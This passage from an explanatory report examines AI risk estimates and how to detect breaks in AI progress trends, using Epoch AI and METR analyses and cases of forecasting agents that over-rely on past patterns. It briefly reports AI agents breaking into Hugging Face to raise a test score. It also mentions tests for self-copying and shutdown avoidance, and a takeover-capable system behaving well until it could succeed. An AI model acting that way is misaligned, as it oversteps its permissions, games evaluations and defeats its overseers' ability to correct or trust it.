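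The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction. The sceptics then gave a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome and the worried group 40 percent. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried group in 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which earlier AI forecasts suggest people judge badly.

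### Is there any suitable reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both groups' starting points. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

They contrast AI risk with the risk of an asteroid strike. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a large one should occur, even though nobody has seen one. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. These estimates work because small and large strikes obey the same physical laws. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond,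 and nobody has comparable laws for predicting those.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why a good track record can't fill this gap. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But such errors affect only about one forecast in a hundred, and they barely change the score when the event doesn't happen. On a common scoring rule, the average difference between the two forecasters is on the order of 0.0001 points a forecast. After 10,000 forecasts, the random variation in their average scores is still about 0.003, or 30 times as large. It would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

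This is a strong argument against taking 3 percent or 0.38 percent at face value, but it also applies to very low estimates. If nothing in the past resembles AI, then the failed prophecies Mueller cites can't show that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. For policy, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict what people may do, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence that the risk is small.

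A single percentage also hides the difference between chance and ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die on which one side certainly has a star and three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A single number between those limits doesn't show that looking at the die would help more than rolling it. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so giving a lower and an upper figure would be more honest.

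### What evidence could count

Critics of the worried side also argue that its case is untestable. When they object that current systems don't behave dangerously, the worried side answers that future ones will be more capable. When they point out that people have kept dangerous things under control before, it answers that a superintelligence would find a way around the controls. Each answer may be correct, but someone who can dismiss every comparison by saying that AI is different will never have to lower their estimate of the risk.

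The charge is fair against anyone who won't say what they expect to see before a disaster, but less fair against the people in the 2023 study, who had to name events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would show by then that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the worried group less worried. On average, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

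The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics cared most about whether AI would help create lethal technologies or visibly seek power in harmful ways. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Neither group would change its mind much because of AI's economic effects or many ordinary measures of its abilities. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems therefore did less to settle the dispute than one might expect, because both groups already thought AI would become very capable.

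The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for, because nobody had told the agents to attack another company. But the agents broke in to get a better test score. An agent that copied itself to other computers to avoid being shut down would be much stronger evidence of the behavior that worries people most.

The speed of AI progress may matter more than the 2023 study suggested. In the mid-2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2 percent if progress was slow and 10 percent if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are still personal estimates, and they are not comparable with the tournament's extinction figures, but they imply that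 someone who expects slow progress should become considerably more worried if progress turns out to be fast.

The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62 percent likely by 2050 and, if it did happen, 25 percent likely to happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance by 2031, so a few years without such a disaster would be only slightly reassuring. Over a longer period, these events could show forecasters how often harms of different sizes occur, as small asteroid impacts do for astronomers. That would work for accidents and cyberattacks, where a large case is much like a small one. It might fail for a loss of control, because a system capable of taking over could behave well until it could succeed.

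## How to detect a break in a trend

Anyone who forecasts from a past pattern assumes the pattern still holds. Some patterns break, so it helps to know how often that happens and how soon someone could notice.

### How common are large jumps?

Between 2015 and 2020 the research group AI Impacts searched history for *discontinuities*, single jumps in a technology that brought many years of progress at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. The group expressed each jump in years of earlier progress:

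jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the jump is equal to 95 years of progress.

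The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years. They called it robust if, in their judgment, the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events met both conditions:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
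| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun of the First World War | Altitude | 227 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
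| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump (12 of 38 in AI Impacts' own summary, which counts one more trend than Grace does). But AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for trends in general.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But the British warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years on a curve that allows for this.

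Two of the case studies were about AI, and neither found a jump of more than ten years' progress. One followed the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other followed error rates in image recognition up to AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom, but it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

### What the largest jumps had in common

The atomic bomb had several unusual features at once. Earlier explosives all released chemical energy, and they had improved about fourfold in a thousand years. The bomb used a new physical principle, nuclear fission, which releases far more energy for the same weight. There was also a threshold to cross, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. And the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

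However, a new scientific discovery is not a reliable sign that a jump is coming. By Grace's rough count, the 20th century produced about 70 discoveries of similar importance, and probably few of them immediately gave people a new capability. Penicillin is on the list, but AI Impacts found no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths after it was introduced.

Other jumps had more to do with what people wanted. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried little explosive, but Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for years before anybody thought it worth building.

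The choice of measure can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. That was far faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything over about 1,400 words.

The intercontinental missile is the most useful case for a forecaster because someone watching the right trends could have predicted it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested one, which cut the minimum time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, and the record-holding plane of 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

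Suppose, with invented numbers, that rockets reach 3,500 knots and double their speed every ten years, while planes fly at 300 knots and get 3 percent faster each year. For the next decade, planes hold every transatlantic record. Then a rocket crosses the Atlantic for the first time, at 7,000 knots. Planes have reached about 400 knots, so the record rises 17-fold, even though neither technology has started improving faster than before. A forecaster who looked only at transatlantic records would have seen no sign of the coming jump, because those records did not yet include rockets.

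Similarly, AI models had been getting better at easier mathematical problems for years before they first solved a famous one.

### Fitting curves to AI progress

Some jumps mark the start of a faster trend. The highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but after a ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. A structural break like this can make a forecast more wrong than a single jump would, because the error keeps growing.

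To look for such a break in AI, researchers need a measure that lasts longer than a single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then chose the numbers that best reproduced the scores under this rule:

log-odds of the score = *a* × (capability − difficulty)

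Here *a* describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models link the tests they did take. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method, with a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this index and three other measures. One was METR's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a human. The other two were based on combined results from several mathematics benchmarks and on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

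Epoch AI compared eight curves. They were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of lines for models with and without reasoning training, and five curves that get steadily steeper. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can follow the past closely just by bending to fit chance variations, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not yet seen:

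1. Take the early part of the record, with at least four or five scores in most cases.
2. Fit all eight curves to it.
3. Use each curve to predict the later scores, and measure its errors over the next six months.
4. Add one more score to the early part and repeat.

This is called expanding-window cross-validation. The best curve is the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also removed scores, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve came out best.

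On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The pair of lines did best overall. In that model, reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

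The test is better evidence that a break happened than that forecasters could have predicted it. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when it was well known that reasoning models mattered. In early 2024, nobody outside the AI companies could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models.

The date of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the index and put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a 90 percent range from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after that range ended. The estimated bend probably came before the release because the lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, connected lines will meet before the jump. With the slopes Epoch AI found, a jump of three points would move the bend five months earlier. But companies changed other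 things in the same period, so the cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself.

### Could the acceleration be an artifact?

Three measures that agree are less convincing if they share the same flaws. For example, the general index and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath scores. If companies had become better at preparing models for benchmarks in 2024, all three measures could have risen faster without an equal gain in what the models could do for users. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, but Epoch AI adjusted for this and got the same result.

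All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have worked especially hard. WeirdML involves code too, but its limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions companies train for. That may be why it showed no acceleration, though it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The acceleration in mathematics and code is well supported, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

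Measurement gets worse as models approach the top of a test. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

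The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would by itself speed up the total's growth.

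In an invented example, one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, $190 billion and $1,270 billion, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold. Neither company's growth rate has changed, and the total can never grow more than tenfold in a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from those three growth rates would expect growth to pass that limit.

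### Why a break takes about a year to see

A break in a trend can stay hidden for months, as Epoch AI's two trend lines show. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, so the lines move apart by about 7 points a year. After six months they differ by about 3.5 points, which is within the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI's range for o1-preview, for example, is 129.7 to 139.7, or about five points either way. New records are also scarce, as Epoch AI had 17 in four years, or about two every six months.

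After a year the lines are 7.1 points apart. The range for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, extends less than three points either way, so a score that precise is enough to distinguish them. But a forecaster who waited for it would already be 7.1 points behind, which is about ten months of progress at the old pace. Many forecasters in early 2025 underestimated the next year's progress, and they made their forecasts when the scores could not yet distinguish the lines.

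A more sensitive test would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. Ho and colleagues tried one on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the pace has just doubled, and that the test would catch a real doubling 90 percent of the time. If the test reports one, the chance that it is real is

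(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 21%

That is a good reason to investigate, but not to announce a break. The same test can also miss a break. On the real data, it showed progress becoming 1.95 times as fast in the spring of 2024, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues required for a detection.

### One method, many tasks

Because these tests are slow, forecasters also look for evidence beyond the curve itself, such as a single method that starts to succeed at tasks with little in common. Every expert system needed its own rules, so success in one subject did little for the next. Reasoning training, by contrast, improved results in both mathematics and programming, which suggested that companies had found something more general than a way to raise scores on one benchmark.

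The alarm would be false if the tasks were more alike than they looked. This training relies on automatic checking, which is possible in both mathematics and programming, so success at both is weaker evidence of a break than it seems.

A developer could also have trained separately for each test. Ho and colleagues found signs of specialization when they compared models' scores with those predicted from each model's overall capability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fault benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Improvement on a task that no developer had targeted and whose answers no program can check would be much better evidence of a general break.

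### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that helps researchers build better AI could cause a break, so forecasters watch for it before test scores clearly change. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

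According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes most of the faster progress that began in 2024, so this would be a second acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

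Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but also that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a reason to look successful.

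A single, unusually large step can be mistaken for a change in a trend's pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data count against that reading. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

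Later scores should make it possible to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores had been rising by 15 points a year. If a larger model adds 7 points once and the pace stays the same, the total gain after six months is 14.5 points. If the pace rises to 29 points a year instead, the gain after six months is also 14.5 points. After a year, however, the gains are 22 and 29 points respectively, and after 18 months they are 29.5 and 43.5.

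The choice of data also matters. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Part of the apparent acceleration would not be real if the earlier scores were too low, but under the second explanation those scores would be a fair guide to the models' abilities.

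A sharp rise in activity without much more research would be another kind of false alarm. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Other programmers have produced far more code with AI, but the amount of software they release has grown much less.

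Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the help researchers must be getting. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple progress. Cotra allowed for a range of assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find, and arrived at a figure of roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

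The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a modest change in the starting figure removes most of the effect. If AI had made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would give 1.8² = 3.2. Staff reports are also poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing. It also noted that people had answered similar surveys unreliably before.

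This uncertainty affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a doubling, so the index alone can't show whether the company has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

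### Specialists who change their minds

Specialists can notice a break in a trend before it shows in the data, as happened with superconductors. Physicists believed that a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a material that superconducted at around that temperature. This was not far above the previous record, but the material was a ceramic rather than a metal alloy, which surprised physicists. The following year another ceramic passed 90 kelvin. The temperature record alone gave little warning of this jump, but a forecaster could have had some by asking physicists why the first ceramic surprised them.

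A change of mind is most informative when it goes against a person's interests or earlier views. The Linux maintainers who started to take AI bug reports seriously in early 2026 are a good example, and Cotra is another. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but by March that forecast looked much too low.

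*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth from five hours would give roughly 50 hours by the end of 2026, so Cotra's forecast was much closer to the old trend than to the new one. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If it does, a forecaster who fully adopted the faster trend could overestimate growth.

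In a false alarm, many specialists may change their minds because of the same mistaken report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several prominent forecasters revised their dates within two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Unless they also had other evidence, their revisions add little evidence beyond the assessment. Specialists can also reverse themselves. Many moved their forecasts later after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025, then earlier again.

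A revision may also correct a bad forecast without reflecting anything new about the world. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Someone watching specialists therefore needs to ask what evidence changed their minds and when it became available.

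### AI forecasters and broken patterns

AI forecasting agents can also rely on an old pattern for too long. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three such failures by agents using Claude Opus 4.6.

In 2025 the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September. An agent put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year at 95 percent in each of two runs. The next amendment came in March 2026. The September package had been a complete overhaul timed for a mid-October deadline, so there was no longer a reason for frequent amendments.

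In another forecast, an agent gave a 25 percent chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because no mayoral election there had reached that number since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. The earlier races had not been competitive, but this one had an independent candidate trying to win over people who couldn't vote in the party primary.

An agent can also mistake a brief movement for a trend. After the Argentine peso had lost 6.5 percent in five days, an agent put an 85 percent chance on a fall of at least 8 percent by the end of the year. An election was six days away, and the government was expected to do well. The government did do well, and the peso rose by about 10 percent the next day. The fall by the end of the year was about 5 percent.

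These cases do not show how often agents make this mistake. FutureSearch's writer found them while looking through bad forecasts, and reports seeing the error more often than its opposite but gives no count. A forecast of 25 or 85 percent can also be reasonable and still miss. The sanctions forecast is harder to excuse, because the agent had noted the deadline and the possibility that the September package might reduce the need for further action. It still gave 95 percent, on the grounds that a pause would contradict "established patterns".
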